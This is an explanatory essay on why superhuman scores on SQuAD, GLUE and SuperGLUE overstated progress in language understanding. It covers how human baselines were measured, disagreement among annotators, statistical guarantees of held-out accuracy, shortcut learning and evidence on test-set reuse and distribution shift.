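# Why high scores on fixed test sets overstated progress in language understanding

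## The benchmarks, their scores and the argument built on them

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search and question answering. Researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are datasets with scoring rules. Most benchmarks have a fixed test set, with the same items for every system and every year, and many come with a human baseline, the score that people got under a stated procedure. Between January 2018 and January 2021, language models passed the human baseline on three of the best-known English benchmarks, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Over the same years, researchers kept finding that models could go from a right answer to a wrong one after small edits to a test item that should make no difference to a competent reader. From these two findings they built an argument about what the scores had meant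 and how the field should test its models.

### How a language model takes a test

The makers of a benchmark divide its items into a training set, which comes with the right answers and which developers use to adjust a model, and a test set, used only for scoring. Usually there is also a small development set, on which developers choose their settings before the final test. The division matters because a model can score much higher on questions it has trained on than on new ones. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a reading test of the same name, reports that the first model for the test scored 91.7 out of 100 on its training questions and 51.0 on new ones. The score that matters is therefore held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on items outside the training set. The training and test items usually come from the same source by the same procedure,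 each drawn independently of the others. Statisticians call such items independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

BERT, a model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), set the pattern for most of the models in this history. The researchers built it in two stages, starting with pretraining. They ran the model over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, hid most of a random 15 percent of the word pieces, and adjusted the model's 340 million internal weights until it could guess the hidden pieces from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had followed another in the source. Neither task requires people to label data, because ordinary text supplies the answers.

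In the second stage, fine-tuning, they added one small output layer and adjusted all the weights again, this time on the labelled training set of a single task. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that anyone starting from the pretrained model could repeat each result in the paper in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. It also produces a separate model for each task, so "BERT's score" on a benchmark with many tasks is the average of scores from separately tuned copies.

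The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right. It works well when there are only a few possible answers. When the answer is a phrase, SQuAD's makers use two measures. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

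Here $P$ is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the system's answer. Suppose a system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", a kind of mismatch that Rajpurkar and colleagues found among their human answers. The exact match score is 0. F1 ignores "the", so $P$ is 2/2, $R$ is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

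Results go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems. Organisers often withhold the test answers to prevent cheating. For GLUE, a developer downloads the test items, runs the system on them and uploads its predictions to a website, which scores them (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*). SuperGLUE works the same way and limits submissions to two a day and six a month, so that nobody can work out the hidden answers by trial and error.

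### What the three benchmarks contain

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, appeared in 2016. Its makers sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. They urged the workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting on the website. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers.

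The task is extractive question answering, in which the system picks the answer out of a passage. One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the right answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the relevant phrase and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. Fine-tuning gives BERT two lists of numbers, $S$ for "start" and $E$ for "end". If $T_i$ is the list of numbers that the model computes for word $i$, then the stretch from word $i$ to word $j$ scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring stretch.

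A system that answers by picking a phrase from the passage always returns something. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out that because every question in the original SQuAD had an answer in the passage, a model could pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the passage. The older version became known as SQuAD 1.1. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling, which it doesn't name. Asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", a careless reader answers with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, when the right response is to abstain. Unanswerable questions make up about half of the test set, and a system that always abstained would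 score 48.9.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, combines nine existing datasets. Four of them test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. In an item from RTE, one of the four, the premise is a report that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Many readers will remember that he did, but the premise does not mention it, so the correct label is "not entailed".

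The overall GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. The table below lists the tasks and the scores that *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) recorded in May 2019 for people and for BigBird, a BERT variant that was then the best system.

| Task | What the system decides | Training items | People | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
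| SST-2 | Is this film review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 92.7 / 92.6 | 89.5 / 89.0 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.6 / 72.7 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 393,000 | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.9 / 87.4 |
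| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |

Where two figures appear, the task has two measures or two test sets, and GLUE averages them. The CoLA and STS-B figures are correlations multiplied by 100, so 66.4 on CoLA does not mean that people judged 66.4 percent of the sentences correctly. Every task has the same weight, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000.

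GLUE also includes about 1,100 handmade NLI items that are meant to show what a model gets wrong and do not count towards the score. In one pair, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced SuperGLUE because GLUE was close to saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. They put out a public call for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. After an initial screening, they tested the remaining candidates on BERT and on people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people. Of the eight tasks they kept, RTE and the pronoun task behind WNLI came from GLUE. The other six cover yes/no questions from Google users (BoolQ), whether a speaker is committed to a claim (CB), cause and effect (COPA), questions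 that draw on several sentences of a paragraph (MultiRC), missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC). Training data is scarce by design. CB has 250 training items, and only ReCoRD has more than 10,000.

### How the scores rose

SQuAD was the first of these benchmarks on which systems outscored people. In early January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba submitted systems that scored 82.650 and 82.440 on exact match, against 82.304 for people. On a test of 9,533 questions, those leads amount to about 33 and 13 questions. Headlines included Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

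People stayed ahead a little longer on F1. According to the AI Index (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, the best F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018. Soon afterwards, Devlin and colleagues reached 93.2 by combining seven BERT models that they had also trained on a second question-answering dataset.

Systems took less than a year to reach the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0. In 2018, the best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3 F1 on it, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. By March 2019 the top score on SQuAD 2.0 was 89.47, which the AI Index counts as passing the human baseline. In 2020 the best systems scored 95.38 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.01 on SQuAD 2.0.

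Scores on GLUE also rose quickly. When it launched in 2018, the best of the organisers' models averaged 70.0, and Wang and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not solve the benchmark. By the end of that year, OpenAI's first GPT model had reached 72.8 and BERT 80.5. On 24 May 2019, BigBird held the record at 83.9. Nangia and Bowman estimated the human score at 87.1.

That remaining gap of 3.2 points came almost entirely from one task, WNLI. No system had yet beaten the strategy of always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1. People led by 30.8 points on that task, which adds 3.4 points to their lead on the nine-task average. Over the other eight tasks, BigBird averages about 86.2 and people about 85.9, though the two took slightly different versions of the QNLI test. Then several groups found a way to generate extra training data for WNLI and raised the score on it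 to 90.4. By early July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the human baseline. Systems were still far behind people on the handmade items that don't count toward the score. The best system result was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a small group of language researchers had averaged 0.80.

When SuperGLUE was released, the best BERT-based system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. The benchmark's makers expected this gap of more than 18 points to be hard to close, but it lasted about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Microsoft model that closed it. A single copy of the model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several copies, had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. A Google entry was just behind at 90.2.

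The DeBERTa ensemble's lead was also uneven. It beat the human baseline on three of the eight tasks and trailed it on five. Without MultiRC, one of those three, it would have lost its half-point overall lead: people averaged about 93.1 on the other seven tasks and the ensemble about 92.3. He et al. called the result a milestone but added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

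### The argument in six steps

Developers who had just beaten a human baseline and then denied that their model understood language as people do were following a common line of thought. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Systems reached the human score on the benchmarks.
2. Small rewrites do not throw a reader with human-level understanding.
3. Small rewrites did throw these systems.
4. So the scores overstated the systems' understanding.
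5. The fault lies in the test sets being fixed.
6. So the remedy is to renew the tests against current models.

Parts of this argument are as old as SQuAD. In 2016 Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much each question differed in grammar from the sentence containing its answer. Their model did worse as the difference grew, but people did not. They took this to suggest that "deep understanding is not distracted by superficial differences", which is close to step 2. Two years later, when systems had passed the human exact-match score, they judged these systems "still far from true language understanding". They based this partly on a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang misled question-answering models by adding a distracting sentence to the passage.

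Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), a group from Facebook and several universities, make the fullest version of this argument in *Dynabench*. They note that GLUE saturated within a year and that models already led the SuperGLUE ranking. They also list many failures: models that could change their answer when one character was changed, NLI models that relied on simple patterns of syntax or on the hypothesis alone, and dialogue models that ignored changes to the earlier conversation. They conclude that standard evaluation methods "overstate the ability of our models to perform the tasks". They propose a web platform, also called Dynabench, where people write items meant to fool the best current models and other people check them, over repeated rounds.

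Step 5 is a slightly stronger claim than any in their paper. Kiela and colleagues directly blame the content of the benchmarks, which in their view contain accidental statistical and social biases that make the tasks easier than they should be. They criticize fixed tests indirectly, by proposing an alternative. Their "guiding hypothesis" is that progress will be faster if researchers collect data and evaluate models dynamically instead of in "the traditional static way". They would also keep using good fixed test sets alongside the renewed ones.

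The conclusion that the scores overstated progress needs only the first three steps, so a reader can accept it and still think that Kiela and colleagues misidentified the cause or proposed the wrong remedy. The reported scores and failures are matters of record, although what a "human score" means depends on how the organisers measured it. Steps 2, 5 and 6 have drawn the most dispute. Critics of step 2 question whether people are as steady under small rewrites as the argument assumes, and whether a machine that stumbles where people do not must therefore lack understanding. The objection to step 5 is that a fixed test set can be sound and a new one can be full of clues that give away the answers, so the trouble may lie in how people write the items and not in how long the items stay in use. The objection to step 6 is that items that people write to defeat one particular set of models may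 reflect the quirks of those models more than the difficulty of the language.

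## What human parity meant on these tests

The claim that systems had reached the human score became news in January 2018, when Microsoft and Alibaba passed people on SQuAD's exact-match measure by a fraction of a point. A Microsoft headline announced an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a human". Microsoft later described its system as the first to achieve parity with people on SQuAD. Alibaba had already claimed to be first, saying in a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune that Microsoft's result became final a day after its own.

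Some of the coverage overstated the results. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, not the test set. CNN wrote that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, said they were not and called the result an academic milestone rather than a practical one.

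The Associated Press was more careful in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), which reported that the systems had beaten "the estimated human score" on one test. The article also reported that when asked which member of the Carolina Panthers, an American football team, made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, Microsoft's system wrongly named Josh Norman, who had four, instead of Kurt Coleman, who had seven. It quoted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had praised the result but wrote that computers were "still a long way" from reading general text as people do.

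### The people behind the SQuAD score

The human score on SQuAD 1.1 came from crowdworkers who earned $9 an hour at a recommended pace of five questions every two minutes. Each test question had at least three answers, one from the worker who wrote it and the others from workers who saw only the passage and the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second answer as the human attempt and marked it against the rest. An exact-match score of 82.3 therefore means that the second answer used the same words as at least one of the others on about 82 percent of the questions.

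Most of the mismatches were about where the answer phrase should begin or end, as with "monsoon trough", rather than real disagreements about the answer. In the first release of the data, people scored an F1 of 93.9 on dates, which have clear boundaries, and 82.4 on verb phrases, which often don't. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn where workers usually begin and end a phrase. The scoring also slightly favoured systems, because the human answer being scored could not also be used as a reference, which left it one fewer answer to match.

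For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 human answers per question and scored the majority answer. They noted that the older method, which scored one person's answer, probably underestimated human performance. The human exact-match score rose to 86.9 even though the new test was harder for machines. Voting may explain part of that rise. Unanswerable questions likely contributed too, because people can't lose points on them by selecting a phrase that is slightly too long or too short.

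Changing how human performance is measured can move the human score by much more than the margins in the headlines. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used its own method to measure human F1 on SQuAD and reported 80.7, while Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 90.5 on their development set. The best published system then scored 77.8, so machines in late 2016 were either almost 13 points or about 3 points behind people, depending on which human score was used.

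Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher, said the SQuAD team had tested people "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities", according to a news article that the blog downes.ca reposted. He added that the workers, who were paid a few cents per question and had a time limit, may not have done their best.

### Non-experts with twenty examples

Nangia and Bowman aimed for a low estimate of human performance on GLUE, which their subtitle calls "conservative." They hired non-experts, gave them short instructions and 20 practice items for each task, and admitted anyone who got at least 65 percent right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. BERT, by comparison, trained on hundreds of thousands of items for some tasks.

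People still beat BigBird, the best system, on six of the nine tasks, but lost on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Their largest loss was 13 points of F1 on QQP, the question-matching task. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions for QQP that matched its labels. They suspected that the labels followed conventions that could be learned from the training data but were not in the instructions.

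Two checks support this suspicion. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training items, its F1 on QQP fell from 72.1 to 51.2, well below the human score. They also rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers had agreed. The human average over the nine tasks rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. People moved ahead of BERT on MRPC and QNLI and closed most of their deficit on QQP. Choosing items on which people agree is bound to raise the human score, but BERT's score would have risen more if the items had simply been easier.

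Human scores also depended on expertise. On CoLA, the grammar task, BigBird scored only 1 point below the crowdworkers. In an earlier study, a panel of five linguistics PhD students had scored 4.9 points higher than those crowdworkers.

### The mixed baseline of SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues measured four of SuperGLUE's eight human scores and took the other four from earlier papers. For the four they measured, workers could practise on up to 30 items, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the test. One of the other scores comes from *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which collected one extra worker's answer to each question.

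Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues audited these baselines in their 2023 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The table combines their findings with the human scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Task | Whose answer counted | Test items people answered | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Majority of five | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 |
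| CB | Majority of five | 100 of 250 | 95.8 / 98.9 |
| COPA | Majority of five | 100 of 500 | 100.0 |
| WSC (pronouns) | Majority of five | All 146 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Majority of five | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 |
| MultiRC | Majority of four | All 166 questions | 81.8 / 51.9 |
| ReCoRD | One worker | All 10,000 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| WiC | Average of individuals | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 |

The overall human score of 89.8 thus averages the results of panels with those of individuals. It also has considerable sampling error. The BoolQ score of 89 on 100 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.89 \times 0.11 / 100}$, or about 3 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 83 and 95. An error of 4 points on that task alone would shift the overall human score by half a point, the size of DeBERTa's lead in January 2021.

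The average also hides differences between tasks. By the time of the audit, people had dropped to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, but they still outscored each of the top five systems on COPA, WSC and WiC. The systems' largest lead, up to 7.8 points of F1, was on MultiRC, the task that had given DeBERTa its overall win.

MultiRC also has some strange labels. One passage reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at the age of 81. Readers asked how old he was must judge each candidate answer separately. The answer key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as right but "81" as wrong, which a careful reader would not do. Tedeschi and colleagues found similar problems in other tasks, but they picked their examples by hand from tasks with suspiciously low human scores and did not estimate how common the errors are.

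Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the scores that Wang and colleagues collected; the MultiRC paper gives no figure. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores. That is plausible, but they did not test it by paying people different amounts for the same task.

They found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that without fair experiments nobody could claim that people were still better either.

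Before SuperGLUE opened, Wang and colleagues had seen that outscoring crowdworkers could mean little. One task they rejected, PAWS-Wiki, tests whether two sentences with much the same words also have the same meaning. BERT scored 91.9 percent on it, and their crowdworkers scored 84. They called their human baselines "admittedly conservative" rather than claiming that the system was superhuman, and noted that the results depended on clear instructions and on the workers' engagement and ability.

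### The majority-label effect

Better pay and instructions would not fix every problem with a human baseline. Competent readers disagree about some items, and the official label is often the answer that most annotators gave. Suppose that people split 70/30 on 30 percent of a test's items and agree on the rest. One careful person, who sides with the majority on 70 percent of the split items, can expect to score

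$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.91$$

or 91 percent. A system that always predicts the majority answer scores 100 percent. It doesn't have to understand any item better than that person does. It only has to pick up which reading is more popular, and thousands of majority-labelled training items are a good guide to that.

A panel of five shrinks the effect without removing it. On an item with a 70/30 split, a random panel votes for the less popular answer about 16 percent of the time. The official labels may themselves come from panels of that size, in which case some of them will be the less popular answer and even the ideal predictor will lose points. If each item has two possible answers and people vote independently, the expected scores are:

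| Who answers | Labels match the whole population's majority | Labels come from another panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Majority of a panel of five | 95.1 | 91.8 |
| System that predicts the population's majority | 100.0 | 95.1 |

In the last column, the system beats the panel by 3.3 points, about the same as the best system's lead over people on BoolQ at the time of the audit.

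Samuel Bowman, who helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, warned in a 2020 talk that models are probably better than people at predicting the most common human answer. The talk, *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, included the example of whether "I ate a burrito" entails "I ate a sandwich". Bowman wanted future test sets on which people would score 99 percent or more, so that legitimate disagreement could not produce a false superhuman result.

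In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied how often people disagree on these judgments. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

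They then asked whether the disagreement was just noise around a single answer. For each pair they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks. If everyone were aiming at the same answer, the extra peaks should not help predict the ten unseen ratings, and for most pairs they didn't. But in 20 percent of the pairs the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight, and there the extra peaks generally did help. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

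In a further experiment, people's ratings varied more as the context grew from a single word to a sentence to a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory because longer texts also demand more of the raters.

They also compared people with BERT directly. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, leaving out the pairs that had new ratings, and checked how often it matched the official labels on those pairs. On MNLI, BERT matched the official label for 82 percent of pairs, while the new raters' majority label matched for 71 percent. On SNLI, an NLI dataset built from image captions, the figures were 89 and 79 percent. On RTE2, one of the sources of GLUE's RTE task, people matched more often than BERT, at 69 percent compared with 46.

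The results for MNLI and SNLI are what the majority-label effect would produce, but other factors could have contributed. To turn ratings into labels, the researchers had to divide the slider scale into three equal parts, which may have reduced the number of matches people got. The sample was also small, at 100 pairs per dataset.

The official label is sometimes not the answer most people would give. Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen to answer six items from WiC. On three items, most of them disagreed with the answer key. The key treats "fall" as having the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 24 people who answered that item disagreed. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate for WiC, but they show how a system could outscore people by learning the patterns in an answer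 key.

### What the systems had achieved

None of this makes the parity claims false if they are read narrowly. The systems answered questions they had not trained on, and they matched the official answers at least as often as the crowdworkers did. The best F1 on SQuAD 1.1 also rose by almost 28 points between 2016 and 2020, a gain that does not depend on the human score. After their checks, Nangia and Bowman still judged BERT "genuinely close to human performance" on GLUE.

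Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the Associated Press in 2018 that a machine could not really do better than people on SQuAD, because people define what counts as correct. He found it impressive that machines had matched people at all.

The first step of the argument therefore holds if "the human score" means the score of lightly trained and sometimes hurried non-experts. The fourth step, that the scores overstated the systems' understanding, has some support even without evidence from rewritten test items, because a system could match those workers and still do worse than a careful reader on clear questions. But that part of the overstatement comes from how researchers measured people, so new test items would not remove it. Bowman wrote in 2020 that the best models outperformed non-experts on nearly all language tasks with simple answer formats, and that they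 "still fail frequently, sometimes in bizarre ways".

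## What accuracy on held-out data guarantees

A test score measures a model's performance only on the items in the test. Researchers care about the score because it lets them infer how the model would do on new items, and statistical theory makes that inference precise.

### The guarantee and its limits

Suppose that test items come from some source, such as crowdworkers writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and that each item is an independent random draw from it. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy over everything the source could produce, and $\hat{A}$ its accuracy on a test of $n$ items. If the developers settled on the model without seeing those items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

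$$P\left(|\hat{A} - A| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The left side is the probability that the test score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin that holds with 95 percent confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The margin is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 items, roughly the size of SQuAD's test set, and 11 points with WNLI's 146 items. The inequality holds for any model, regardless of how it works or how many weights it has.

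The guarantee also works well when many models are compared. If 1,000 models take the same test, some will probably score too high by luck. A margin that covers all of them at once allows each model a thousandth of the 5 percent risk, so 0.00005 replaces 0.05 in the formula. The margin grows to just 2.3 points, but it is valid only if the developers fixed all 1,000 models before testing any of them.

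Small differences between good systems are harder to detect, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of test items. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of a system's errors as a rise from 80 to 81. They estimate that detecting the smaller rise takes about 100 times as many test items. A simple binomial calculation gives a factor of about 12, because scores near 100 percent vary less, but even that would require far more items than SQuAD has.

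*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify inferring accuracy on the source from a test score. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out contamination (test items in the training data). They must also be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. Nobody can check the i.i.d. condition directly, so it mainly guides data collection and limits which population the score describes.

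Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on one source. It does not extend to text from other sources, and it is very weak for rare cases. If 1 percent of a source's items contain a double negative, a model can fail every one of them and lose only one percentage point. A test of 10,000 items would include about 100 of them, enough to measure accuracy on double negatives only to within about 14 points. The guarantee also does not cover the reasons for a model's answers, since a right answer counts in full however the model reached it.

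### How unequal models get equal scores

Accuracy is a weighted sum over the kinds of item in a source:

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of items of kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on that kind. The source of the items determines the weights. Models can reach the same total with very different accuracies on each kind.

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 95 percent of a benchmark's items and the wrong answer on the other 5 percent. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset without requiring the skill the dataset is meant to test. One model uses only the shortcut. Another has the intended skill and gets 5 percent of the items in each group wrong.

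| Model | Items where the shortcut works | Items where it fails | Score on a 95/5 mix | Score on a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Competent | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The two models tie on the benchmark, and they are also equally accurate over everything the source could produce. They would still tie on a larger test set, or on a new one drawn from the same source every year. To separate the models, a tester has to change the mix of items or report accuracy on each kind separately. The fault in this example is the composition of the test, and it would be present from the day the test was released.

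Changing the mix of test items has its own risks. Bowman and Dahl note that if a model makes any errors, a tester could build a benchmark entirely from those errors, and the model would score zero. A low score on a changed mix is informative only if the tester can defend the change, for instance because a competent reader finds the added items easy.

### Whether reuse inflated the scores

Repeated testing can also make scores misleading, even when models use no shortcuts. The guarantee requires developers to choose their models without seeing the test items, but on a public leaderboard they see each score and then decide what to try next. Over the years, they could end up with models that suit those particular items, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the danger with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. Anyone who tests enough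 colours of jelly bean will eventually find one that seems linked to acne by chance.

Using earlier test scores to choose new answers can, in principle, inflate a score substantially. Someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers are hidden, reverse every set that scores below 50 percent, and then answer each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sets. The combined answers would score about 60 percent, although the same procedure would get 50 percent on new questions. The error is ten points, compared with the margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Limits on submissions, like SuperGLUE's six a month, slow this process.

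To find out whether it had happened in practice, researchers built new test sets by the old procedures and ran existing models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image benchmarks: ImageNet, where systems name the object in a photograph, and the smaller CIFAR-10. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts, shown here in terms of accuracy:

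$$\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{change of source}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{new}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Sampling error could explain a drop of about one point on the new ImageNet test, which had 10,000 images. Accuracy actually fell by 11 to 14 points, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. One model's drop would not be enough to tell whether the cause was adaptivity or a change of source. But if adaptivity were the cause, later models should lose more than earlier ones, because their developers had more past scores to learn from.

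More accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new ImageNet test. AlexNet, the model that made neural networks dominant in the field in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, while the best model in the study fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test went with 1.7 on the new one.

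Recht and colleagues suspected that they had chosen slightly harder photographs. They had asked crowdworkers to select the images that showed a given object, and some correct images got more votes than others. They then built two more test sets from the same pool, using images with more votes. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the fewest votes, 3.2 points lower on the middle set and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most votes. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same website. A detail of how people filtered the images therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the range of scores across nearly all the neural networks in the study.

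Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out one form of overfitting, in which reusing the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount. Evidence from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, makes that less likely. Competitors see a public ranking throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

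For language, the best evidence concerns SQuAD. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on four new test sets. One used new articles from the same list of prominent Wikipedia pages as SQuAD, in versions from around June 2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers gave crowdworkers the original instructions, website design and time limits, and adjusted their pay for inflation.

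Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from the original scores by an average of only 1.5 F1 points. We would expect some difference, because the original test questions come from just 46 articles and so are not really independent draws. The top models showed no sign of the plateau that adaptive overfitting would produce. Scores on the public development set, which developers had used heavily and whose answers anyone could download, also matched those on the hidden test set. The three exceptions were models that had trained on the development questions.

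Changing the source of the text made a much bigger difference. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. To see whether the new questions were harder, Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 from each set, after practising on 500 and checking their answers. The table compares their scores with those of three models, including XLNet, the top system in the study, and BiDAF, which predates BERT.

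| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The models were trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, while the people had read all sorts of text, so the comparison does not isolate reading skill. Still, it shows that models and people can tie on text from one source and differ by ten points on text from another. Miller and colleagues could not explain why Amazon reviews were so hard for the models. Differences in answer type, the grammar of the questions and the reasoning they required explained little of the drop.

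The same table complicates the claim that scores overstated progress. Between BiDAF and XLNet, F1 rose by 17.9 points on SQuAD and by 25.5 on Amazon reviews, which neither model had trained on. SQuAD scores were misleading about how close systems were to human performance, but the improvement they recorded was real. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion about ImageNet, where the evidence supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how often a model will be right on other data.

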